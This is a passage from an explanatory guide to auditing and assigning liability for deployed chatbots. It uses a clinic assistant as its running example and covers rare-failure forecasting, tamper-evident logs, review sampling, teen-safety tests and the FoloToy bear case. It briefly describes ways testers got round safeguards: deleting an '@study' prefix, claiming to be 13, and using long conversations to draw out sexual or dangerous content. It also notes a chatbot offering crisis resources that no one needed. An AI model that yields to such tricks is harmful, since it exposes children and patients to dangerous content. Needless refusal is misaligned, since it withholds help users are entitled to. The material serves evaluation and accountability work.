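| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

In this example, the worst query in a test of 1,000 gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, which a tester would almost certainly miss. The worst query in a million gives one about once in 15 tries.

The team tested the method on Anthropic's models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *q* among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, so the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low give an operator false confidence, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical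 method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a model can calculate directly. In a smaller test, closer to an operator's situation, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for key words that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were considerably more accurate in this test, with an average error of about a factor of 1.5, but it required generating at least a million answers.

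The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. If the clinic tests its assistant in summer and a dangerous infection spreads in winter, the questions will change and the line may no longer fit. Attackers deliberately break the assumption by changing their questions after seeing which ones fail. Jones and colleagues didn't test either kind of change.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method that reduces the sampling needed for a single query. The method creates an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then corrects the estimate for the difference. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need 10,000 answers to expect one harmful example. Like OutGuard, it needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on hosted models.

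*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models whose internals an operator cannot access. It measured extreme consumption of computing resources in ten open-weight models and two leading ones. Someone would still have to show that the method works for answers that omit a danger sign or include an unrequested dose, which are much harder to detect automatically.

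## Auditing the whole pipeline

The risk formula is only as accurate as the rates an operator puts into it, and the rates vendors publish from their own tests don't describe the operator's service. An audit measures the service's actual rates, which requires a log detailed enough to reconstruct any single answer months later.

### The record of one answer

Suppose the unrequested paracetamol dose had reached the screen of the visitor who asked about a fever and Saturday hours. The clinic's software might have stored this:

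| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time, route and software version | 14:02, website chat, version 31 |
| Policy version | 7 |
| Gate's verdict, score and threshold | Pass, 0.04, threshold 0.10 |
| Exact prompt sent | System prompt 12, opening-hours text, visitor's message |
| Model requested and model that answered | The same dated version |
| Stop reason | Normal end |
| Draft | Advice on fever, Saturday hours, a dose |
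| Output check's verdict and score | Pass, 0.08 |
| Text displayed | Identical to the draft |

An auditor can tell from this entry that the gate was right, the generator added the dose and the output check missed it. Staff can use the gate's score to calculate, without running the gate again, how many past messages a different threshold would have blocked. The displayed text needs its own field because a bug can show a visitor a draft that the output check rejected.

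*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, describes records of this kind as an emerging practice with no standard format, so the clinic has to design its own. The paper also points out that a model's documentation describes what its makers intended, while changes to the prompt and the retrieved documents alter the running system. A log avoids that problem, but it doesn't establish that an answer was correct, so somebody still has to read the answers.

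Version numbers are useful only if staff keep the old versions and know why each was replaced. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a chronological record that links each technical change to the people who own or approved it. The clinic's record would show who raised the gate's threshold, when, and after which tests. According to the paper, such trails are likely to have gaps because no single organisation controls a model's whole life cycle. The clinic can log the model's dated name, for example, but not changes the provider makes to its servers.

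An auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. The code for each entry, *h*ᵢ, covers both that entry and the previous code:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by entry *i*)

If someone alters or reorders old entries, the codes no longer match. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, includes such a chain and explains that it can't detect the deletion of the latest entries, or of all of them, because what remains is still a valid chain. The clinic can detect these deletions by sending the latest code and the number of entries to its outside auditor every night.

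### Privacy and retention

The same log also contains what patients typed about their illnesses. *PerceptFence* records only decisions, never the raw text or speech. A clinic that did this could count the messages its gate had blocked, but it couldn't find out whether the gate was right to block them. Storing a hash of each message wouldn't help an auditor either, and it would protect patients poorly, because anyone with the log could hash likely short messages and look for matches.

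A reasonable compromise is to keep the two kinds of data for different periods. Verdicts, scores, version numbers and stop reasons reveal little about a visitor, so the clinic could keep them for years. It could keep the text slightly longer than the interval between audits, say four months for a quarterly audit. It would then delete all the text except the conversations that reviewers had selected, and mask the names and contact details in those.

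The clinic could mask any phone number that its text patterns find and keep the rest of the question for review, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves questions with personal data out of the log. Some personal details would still get through, so the clinic should also limit who can read the text and record each time somebody does.

### The audit in steps

The UK AI Security Institute wrote *Principles for safeguard evaluation* for companies that develop the most capable models and want to prevent misuse, but the order of its steps also suits a clinic. Before any testing, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.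 Its follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, offers an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

The requirement "The assistant gives no doses" is too vague to test, because every model will eventually break it. The clinic could instead require that fewer than one in 2,000 answers to visitors' good-faith questions contain a dose or a dangerous omission. The clinic needs a separate requirement for people who try to trick the assistant, since their success rate depends on how hard they try.

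The audit itself then has five steps:

1. Test each part alone. Give the gate messages, and the output check drafts, for which staff have already agreed the right verdict. Send approved requests straight to the generator and read its drafts. Feed the surrounding software awkward responses too, such as a timeout, an empty refusal or a label with a stray full stop.
2. Test the pipeline end to end. Type messages into the public page as a visitor would, and judge the text that appears. Repeat this for every other route to the model.
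3. Sample live traffic. Read random answers and random blocked requests, since otherwise the clinic learns of a false block only if a visitor complains.
4. Attribute each failure to a part, using the log.
5. Repeat the tests whenever the policy, system prompt, threshold, retrieved documents or model changes, and whenever a statistical test suggests that the provider has changed the model. Add every failure found so far to the test set.

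End-to-end tests should include whole conversations. *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a US group that assesses technology for children, found that chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted answers to a single clear message about mental health but did much worse in longer exchanges.

Each test also needs several runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 runs of the same prompt. A single run agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs agreed 95% of the time. The paper therefore recommends at least three runs per prompt. Three runs are enough to learn how a model usually behaves, but the clinic needs to count every harmful answer, even when most runs are safe. A harmful answer that appears on average once in 20 runs has only a 14% chance of appearing in three.

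*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that testing a model only with its safeguards, or only without them, can mislead. The paper is about leading AI companies, but the clinic has the same problem. If the complete pipeline gives no doses in 500 tests, the gate may be preventing many doses or none. Staff can find out by repeating the tests on a private copy with the gate switched off. If the copy also gives no doses, the clinic is relying on the model's own behaviour, which the provider can change.

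For attribution, the log usually points to the fault:

| What the log contains | What to fix |
|---|---|
| A forbidden request with a gate score below the threshold | The gate or its threshold |
| A permitted request, a draft with a dose, and a pass from the output check | The system prompt or model, and the output check |
| A good draft, a fail from the output check, and a fixed text on screen | The output check |
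| A bad draft, a fail from the output check, and the same draft on screen | The software that joins the parts |
| A refusal as the stop reason and an empty text on screen | The handling of provider refusals |

The second row has two faults, and the audit should count both, because repairing either would have prevented the harmful answer. Staff can test a suspected cause by replaying the request with one part changed. If a stricter system prompt removes the dose in all 20 replays, the original prompt was probably at fault. But if the original prompt also gives no dose in 20 replays, the failure was rare, and 20 replays can't show whether the new prompt has fixed it.

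### Parts that pass alone and fail together

A visitor with a legitimate question gets a good answer only if the gate approves the question, the generator answers it well and the output check passes the answer. Suppose that they do so 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the same illustrative figures for the three safety layers of a care robot. From these figures alone, the best guarantee for the whole is:

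0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

This is the worst case, in which no visitor meets more than one failure, so the 5%, 10% and 8% who are let down are all different people. If the failures were independent, 79% of visitors would get a good answer, and if they overlapped as much as possible, 90% would. Overlap helps here because a visitor who meets two failures still loses only one answer, but it does damage when two checks are looking for the same harmful answer. The clinic can't tell from separate pass rates how much the failures overlap, so it has to test the parts together. Rules behave similarly. COPAL's models followed single rules well but broke them in combination.

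Other failures occur where the parts of the pipeline connect. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives two examples from the restrictions OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Study mode guides students through homework with hints, and it typically worked when they stayed in it. Parents can schedule hours for it, but the software applies the schedule by putting "@study" in front of the student's message, where the student can delete it. When testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Testers also told ChatGPT that they were 13 while using accounts registered to adults. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but the teen restrictions never switched on. Testing only Study mode, or only whether the model can recognise a child, would have missed both problems.

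### How many answers to review

Suppose reviewers read *n* randomly chosen answers and find none harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The clinic's requirement of one in 2,000 is a rate of 0.05%, so showing that the service meets it takes 3/0.0005, or about 6,000 reviews. At two minutes each, that is 200 hours of work. The limit rises if reviewers find anything:

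| Answers reviewed | Limit if none is harmful | Limit if one is | Limit if two are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 6,000 | 0.050% | 0.079% | 0.105% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% |

Even if a service meets the requirement, the audit may fail to show it. The chance that all 6,000 reviews come out clean is 9% if the true rate is 0.04%, and about 55% if it is 0.01%. The clinic should plan for more than 6,000 reviews or accept a looser claim.

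The calculation also assumes that the reviewed answers are independent. Answers from the same conversation tend to be good or bad together, so reviewers should pick conversations at random and take one answer from each.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours a low rate over a high one. If the alternatives are a rate *p* and half that rate, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

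[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

When *p* is 1%, 458 clean tests cut those odds to a tenth. When *p* is 0.05%, cutting them to a tenth would take about 9,200 clean tests, and the clinic's 6,000 clean reviews cut them only to between a quarter and a fifth. Kaur concludes that ordinary test collections are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Besides an adequate sample size, Kaur requires that the test inputs represent what users send and that good results extend beyond the examples tested. A random sample of live traffic represents what users send during the period it covers, which invented test questions can't do. But invented tests can distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one much more efficiently. In Kaur's illustration, one failed attack that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time provides as much evidence as about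 4,400 ordinary prompts when the failure rates to distinguish are 0.1% and 0.05%. The gap between the attack's success rates on the two systems matters more than how high those rates are, because an attack that breaks both systems 90% of the time wouldn't help distinguish them.

### Reviewing risky answers more often

Most of 6,000 random answers will be about opening hours and parking. The clinic can find more failures per hour by sampling risky answers more heavily, provided it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. Pinterest measures harmful content this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, which has run daily for over a year and estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content.

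Suppose that the clinic gives 100,000 answers in a quarter. In 5,000 of them, the output check's score was close to its threshold or the text mentioned a medicine. Reviewers read 1,000 answers from each group:

| | Risky answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers found | 20 | 0 |
| Rate in the sample | 2% | 0% |

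Dividing 20 by 2,000 gives 1%, which is far too high, because half of the reviews came from a group with only 5% of the answers. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the traffic:

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.1%

That is about 100 harmful answers in the quarter. A random sample of 2,000 would probably have contained only two of them, too few to reveal any pattern in what went wrong.

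The ordinary group remains the main source of uncertainty. Even after 1,000 reviews that find no harmful answers, its rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 285 harmful answers, nearly three times the number estimated for the risky group. A team that reads only flagged conversations will find many problems to fix but won't learn the total number of harmful answers.

Pinterest's system has no fixed groups. Each item's chance of selection rises with the number of views and with a risk score from another model. If answer *i* has a selection chance *s*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the clinic could estimate its rate as:

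rate = sum of (*y*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ) / sum of (1/*s*ᵢ)

An answer with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 answers. Dobi and colleagues give every item some chance of selection and assign a typical score to items without one. The clinic should do the same for requests that got no verdict from the gate, because weighting cannot correct for answers that had no chance of selection.

### When the reviewers are wrong

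These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harmful answer they read. If they miss 20% of them, a sample in which they find none has to be a quarter larger to support the same claim, or 7,500 reviews instead of 6,000. Pinterest checks its labelling model against the majority verdict of three people, and the clinic could have three clinicians independently read a small subset of its answers.

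A language model can label all 100,000 answers, but even a small rate of false alarms distorts the result when harm is rare. Let *r* be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, and *L* the share of all answers that it flags. The true rate is then:

*θ* = (*L* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true rate and *f* are both 0.1%, so about half of the flagged items are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula with a confidence interval. The interval allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which an evaluator estimates from human-labelled examples.

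The correction works best when the thing being measured is common. Suppose the clinic's judge flags 0.6% of answers and catches 90% of the harmful ones. If *f* is 0.5%, the true rate is 0.11%. If *f* is 0.4%, the true rate is twice that, and if the clinic overestimates *f* as 0.7%, the formula gives a negative rate. To measure *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 19,000 harmless answers, about three times the 6,000 reviews the judge was supposed to replace.

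*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommend products or films that aren't in a catalogue. For films, the judge's error rate was based on only three examples of a missing title, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero, which is impossible. The judge's 8 false alarms and 16 misses also partly cancelled out, leaving a net error of 8. An audit should report false alarms and misses separately.

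Reusing old error rates for a new model is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can still work when the mix of answers changes, if the judge's error rates stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's error rates can differ sharply between the models it grades. On biology exam questions, the difference *r* − *f* for one judge, Mistral Large (counting correct answers instead of harmful ones), was 0.38 with answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 with answers from Gemma 3. The difference would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. The formula divides by this difference, so a low value magnifies small errors. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing error rates between models made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. The clinic should therefore label a new set of answers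 each time it changes the generator.

At the clinic's rates, the judge is more useful for choosing what people read. Clinicians could read all 600 flagged answers, which removes the false alarms, and a random 3,000 of the other 99,400, for a total of 3,600 reviews. If 100 of the flagged answers prove harmful and none of the sampled ones do, the total number of harmful answers is probably between 100 and 200. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) refines this by assigning fewer human reviews to areas where the judge predicts human ratings well. This saves the most reviews when the judge is good in some areas and poor in others. The clinic's judge might well be reliable on doses, which are visible in the text, but poor at noticing when an answer omits danger signs, so the clinicians should concentrate on those omissions.

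### Singapore's pilot audits

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how outside testers examined complete applications. The foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency, paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed such applications with 16 testing firms. Testers of HealthHub AI, a health assistant, scored how well it blocked requests outside its policy. One test of Changi Airport's assistant measured the opposite error, the share of refused requests that it should have answered.

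The foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot's report gives no failure rates, but it is more useful on the practical difficulties. Thirteen of the 17 projects struggled to find or generate suitable test data. Four lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, and five faced confidentiality, privacy or security limits, which in some cases restricted access to the system prompt. An operator can make sure detailed records exist by designing its log before it hires a tester.

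At Changi General Hospital, the application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. The testers first compared its final recommendation with an expert's. They then added two intermediate checks, one on the facts the model had extracted and another on the recommendation the hospital's guideline would give for those facts. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the later step is at fault. Ordinary code could run both checks, so they didn't depend on another language model's judgment. The foundation recommends such intermediate tests mainly for high-stakes applications because they take more work.

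Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours. By the rule above, 300 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, even if the tests resemble real use. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts. A guest article in the report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

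The pilot also led to draft testing guidance called the Starter Kit, which initially covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. "Undesirable content" is the closest of these to the clinic's rule on doses, but the clinic would have to write its own tests. According to the OECD, the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

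### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's October 2026 report on ChatGPT for Teens covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the August launch and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, which is good practice because testers then can't adjust the standard to fit the results. The table gives the share of answers to those 201 prompts that contained each kind of help.

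| Help in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The three-point fall in the third row is only about six answers, and chance could easily explain it if each prompt ran once. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is harder to explain by chance, but its cause is unclear. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, which would look the same as an effect of the new teen settings. It also didn't measure how often its raters agreed. The test included a check for excessive caution, in which ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't need one.

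The most disputed finding concerns alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations of up to an hour that explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No alerts arrived for these accounts, but four arrived during the longer programme of tests, on accounts that testers had used for weeks. The report concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

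In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, OpenAI argued that the bulk of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". The company told Common Sense Media that alerts can work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, but it added this to a help page only after reviewing the draft. Common Sense Media then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, told NPR in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that several accounts past the activation period had still produced no alerts.

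If Siegel is right about those accounts, the delay can't explain every missing alert. But the report doesn't say how many there were or how long each had been linked, so a reader can't tell how much evidence remains if the other accounts are excluded. The objection also weakens the conclusion about history, because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks. Alerts about eating disorders have a similar problem, because OpenAI switched them on only on 10 September and two of the four invented teenagers in the test had eating disorders. One screenshot that seems to come from this test is dated 17 September, but the report doesn't date the other conversations.

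The objection has little bearing on the crisis referrals, because teenagers get the other restrictions whether or not a parent has linked an account. It also doesn't excuse the delay for parents, who couldn't have known about the delay when they linked their accounts. KSL reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose services it evaluates, although in this case OpenAI disputes the result.

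A better test would be to link new accounts, leave them unused for a day and then hold the same conversations. If alerts arrived, the activation delay would probably explain the earlier lack of alerts. If none did, the case that history matters would be much stronger. The published captions record each account's age, price tier, memory setting and test date, but not the time of linking, on which the dispute depends.

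A clinic could make the same mistake by testing a new policy before all its servers have loaded it. Its testers can guard against this by recording every test in the ordinary log, where the policy version in each entry shows which rules the gate applied.

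## Who answers for the output

An audit can trace a harmful answer to the generator, but the person it harmed will normally complain to the operator, whose name is on the product. The operator may then blame the provider, which will point to its terms of use. A dispute of this kind became public in November 2025 over a talking teddy bear.

### The FoloToy bear

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested toys with built-in chatbots in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. They bought four toys and could fully test three. One was Kumma, a $99 bear from FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model through a web page.

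In short exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex and drugs, although Kumma often gave some information first. In later conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, Kumma, running on GPT-4o, described sexual practices in detail and introduced ones nobody had mentioned, including role play between teachers and students. It also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches.

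The bear's most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from a different model, Mistral Large, which the researchers had selected. Press reports often did not make this clear. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* describes the match instructions but names only GPT-4o. The distinction affects who should answer for the instructions, since OpenAI had no part in an answer that another company's model generated.

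Murray and colleagues present the answers as a sample and think it unlikely that a child would ask the same questions in the same way. Their tests show what the bear could say, but not how often children heard it. The researchers mention the toys' "guardrails" but don't describe how FoloToy's worked, so it's unclear whether anything checked a child's words before the model received them. Another toy, Miko 3, usually treated each prompt as a new conversation. The researchers note that this left fewer ways for inappropriate topics to come up, which supports keeping histories short.

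PIRG published its findings on 13 November. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later without disclosing the terms, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit. Bacon (2025) reported in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* that the bear was back on sale by the end of the month, after what the company called a "rigorous review".

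The repair seems to have worked. When PIRG retested the bear in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the bear cut off even long inappropriate conversations in PIRG's next annual tests. Alilo, the maker of a toy rabbit, had also promised a review after PIRG's 2025 tests, but its rabbit gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026.

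### Who should protect the child

When PIRG asked OpenAI why other companies could put its models in toys, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe". It also said that it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues replied that it wasn't clear whether developers had to use those tools. They also asked why OpenAI lets other companies build chatbots for children under 13 when it doesn't allow those children to use its own.

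OpenAI's position has a practical basis. The toymaker knows that a child is listening and can choose the topics, the length of a conversation and the checks around the model, while the provider might see only text. But this division of labour works only if the toymaker is competent, and PIRG tested how much providers find out about a toymaker's competence before granting access.

In a test that PIRG published in March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating a toy bear on each of three platforms, in under 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, Anthropic's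 and OpenAI's, so Anthropic's questions didn't prevent PIRG from building the bear there.

OpenAI replied that its rules cover every developer and that it runs classifiers to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. PIRG's test measured what happens at sign-up, so it doesn't contradict this. Later monitoring would find very little from a test bear with no customers. R.J. Cross, who led the research, objected that the providers were "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away".

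PIRG also found that FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said the company's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't have, or it may have opened another account. Parents had no way to tell which. A suspension is a weak sanction if a company can get round it with a new email address.

### What the providers' policies require

An operator accepts the provider's usage policy when it signs up. The table summarises OpenAI's policy of October 2025, Anthropic's of September 2025, and Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 together with its terms for the Gemini API. Providers revise these documents, so an operator needs to check the version in force.

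| | Disclosure | Human review | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No deceit or impersonation | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved in tailored medical or legal advice, and a person must review high-stakes decisions | No exposure to age-inappropriate content |
| Anthropic | A customer-facing chatbot must identify itself as AI at the start of each session | In healthcare, law and other high-risk areas, a qualified professional must review output before a consumer receives it | Products for minors need additional safeguards |
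| Google | No passing off generated content as human work in order to deceive | A person must supervise automated decisions that could damage someone's rights in areas such as healthcare | No use in services aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them |

Google's ban on products for minors is the strictest of the three, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed the toys used Gemini.

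OpenAI's rule concerns tailored advice, so a gate that stops requests for a diagnosis or a dose also helps the clinic keep to its contract. Google's API terms go further and forbid using the service for any medical advice. Anthropic's policy classes patient care and medical guidance as high-risk, but not general wellness tips. An answer about a child's fever could plausibly count as medical guidance, and then a clinician would have to read it before the parent does. The clinic has no one on duty at two in the morning, so its safest course would be to have clinicians approve prewritten answers for such questions, or to get the provider's written view of what the policy requires.

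A provider can suspend an operator that breaks its policy, and FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models within a day of PIRG's report. Everything that depends on the generator then stops at once, including any output check that runs on the same account. A clinic that runs its gate on its own machine could keep the page open and answer every message with a fixed text. It could also prepare a second provider's model, if it has tested its system prompt on that model and its privacy notice covers both companies. But answers that broke one provider's rules on medical advice may well break the other's.

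### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, OpenAI is the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and a toymaker that builds the model into a bear and sells the bear under its own name is the provider of an AI system. A clinic that builds its own assistant is also the provider of an AI system. If it bought a finished assistant from a software company, it would normally be a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

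Article 53 mainly requires the maker of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public health. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but makers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026.

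Article 53 requires the model's maker to give information to the system's maker, and leaves the system's maker to use it. It doesn't require the model's maker to vet its customers, which was PIRG's complaint. An operator doesn't take over the duties for the model merely by writing a system prompt. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as the maker of a new one only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

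The operator's own duties depend on what its system is for. Under Article 50, a system that talks to people must be designed so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems are much heavier and include risk management, human oversight and automatic logging. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

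High-risk uses include triaging emergency patients. The regulated products include medical devices and toys, but only those that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. An assistant that gives opening hours and general information probably belongs to neither group, but one that interpreted a patient's symptoms might count as a medical device. Classification under the Act depends on the purpose that the maker states in its instructions and advertising, so the clinic's written policy against diagnosis helps to keep the assistant out of the high-risk group. The policy would help much less if the clinic's website invited visitors to use the assistant for diagnosis.

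### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce. Compensation for injured people comes under other laws, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server.

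Under the directive, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the needs of the group it is meant for. FoloToy didn't claim on its website to have strong guardrails, but a court would probably still expect a teddy bear to be safe for children.

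The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If both the finished product and a component are defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either manufacturer, and neither can exclude that liability by contract. A hosted model could well count as a component of a talking toy. The provider might argue that its model wasn't defective, because it supplied the model on condition that the toymaker add safeguards for children.

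A clinic's assistant raises a harder problem because the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea under the old directive in *VI v Krone*. A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

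A clinic could argue that a wrong dose on a screen is the same kind of thing. The patient could answer that the software produced the dose, rather than a person writing it for publication, and that the check designed to stop it failed. The patient's argument seems stronger for a gated pipeline, because a malfunctioning check is a software fault, but courts have not yet settled the point.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

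A Canadian tribunal applied ordinary negligence law to a chatbot's wrong answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

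British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website over another.

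The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't establish what kind of software the chatbot used. Its reasoning would apply at least as easily to a generator, whose answers are less predictable. The decision also covers purely financial loss like Moffatt's, which the EU directive doesn't.

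### Gates and logs as evidence

None of these texts mentions a safety gate, so we can only infer how a court would treat one. In a negligence case like Moffatt's, a gate and an output check should help the operator, because they are evidence of care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. An operator that could produce its policy, its test results and the date of its last audit would be in a better position, even if the answer was wrong.

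Under the Product Liability Directive, the same evidence of care would help the operator less, because a careful manufacturer is still liable for a defective product. A gate helps if it makes the product safer or prevents the injury. The log may matter more than the gate here. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the operator to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and if the operator refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The operator could use a log of the draft, the verdicts and the displayed text to prove that a parent received the fixed text about pharmacists and not a dose. If the operator has paid compensation, it could also use the log to show which model wrote the answer, which could help it recover part of the money from the provider.

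The same records could count against the operator. The clinic's rule against giving doses shows that it foresaw the danger. If staff reviewed 30 earlier answers containing doses in the log and changed nothing, a lawyer could argue that the clinic knew its check was failing. Records showing that the gate had failed open for weeks would look even worse. The clinic can defend its choice of threshold if it wrote down its reasons at the time and tested the result, but it would struggle if the only recorded reason was that visitors had complained about refusals.

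Keeping fewer records wouldn't solve this. Moffatt had a screenshot, and a claimant with one doesn't need the operator's log. Without a log, the operator would have no record of its own to compare with the screenshot, even if the screenshot was incomplete or forged.

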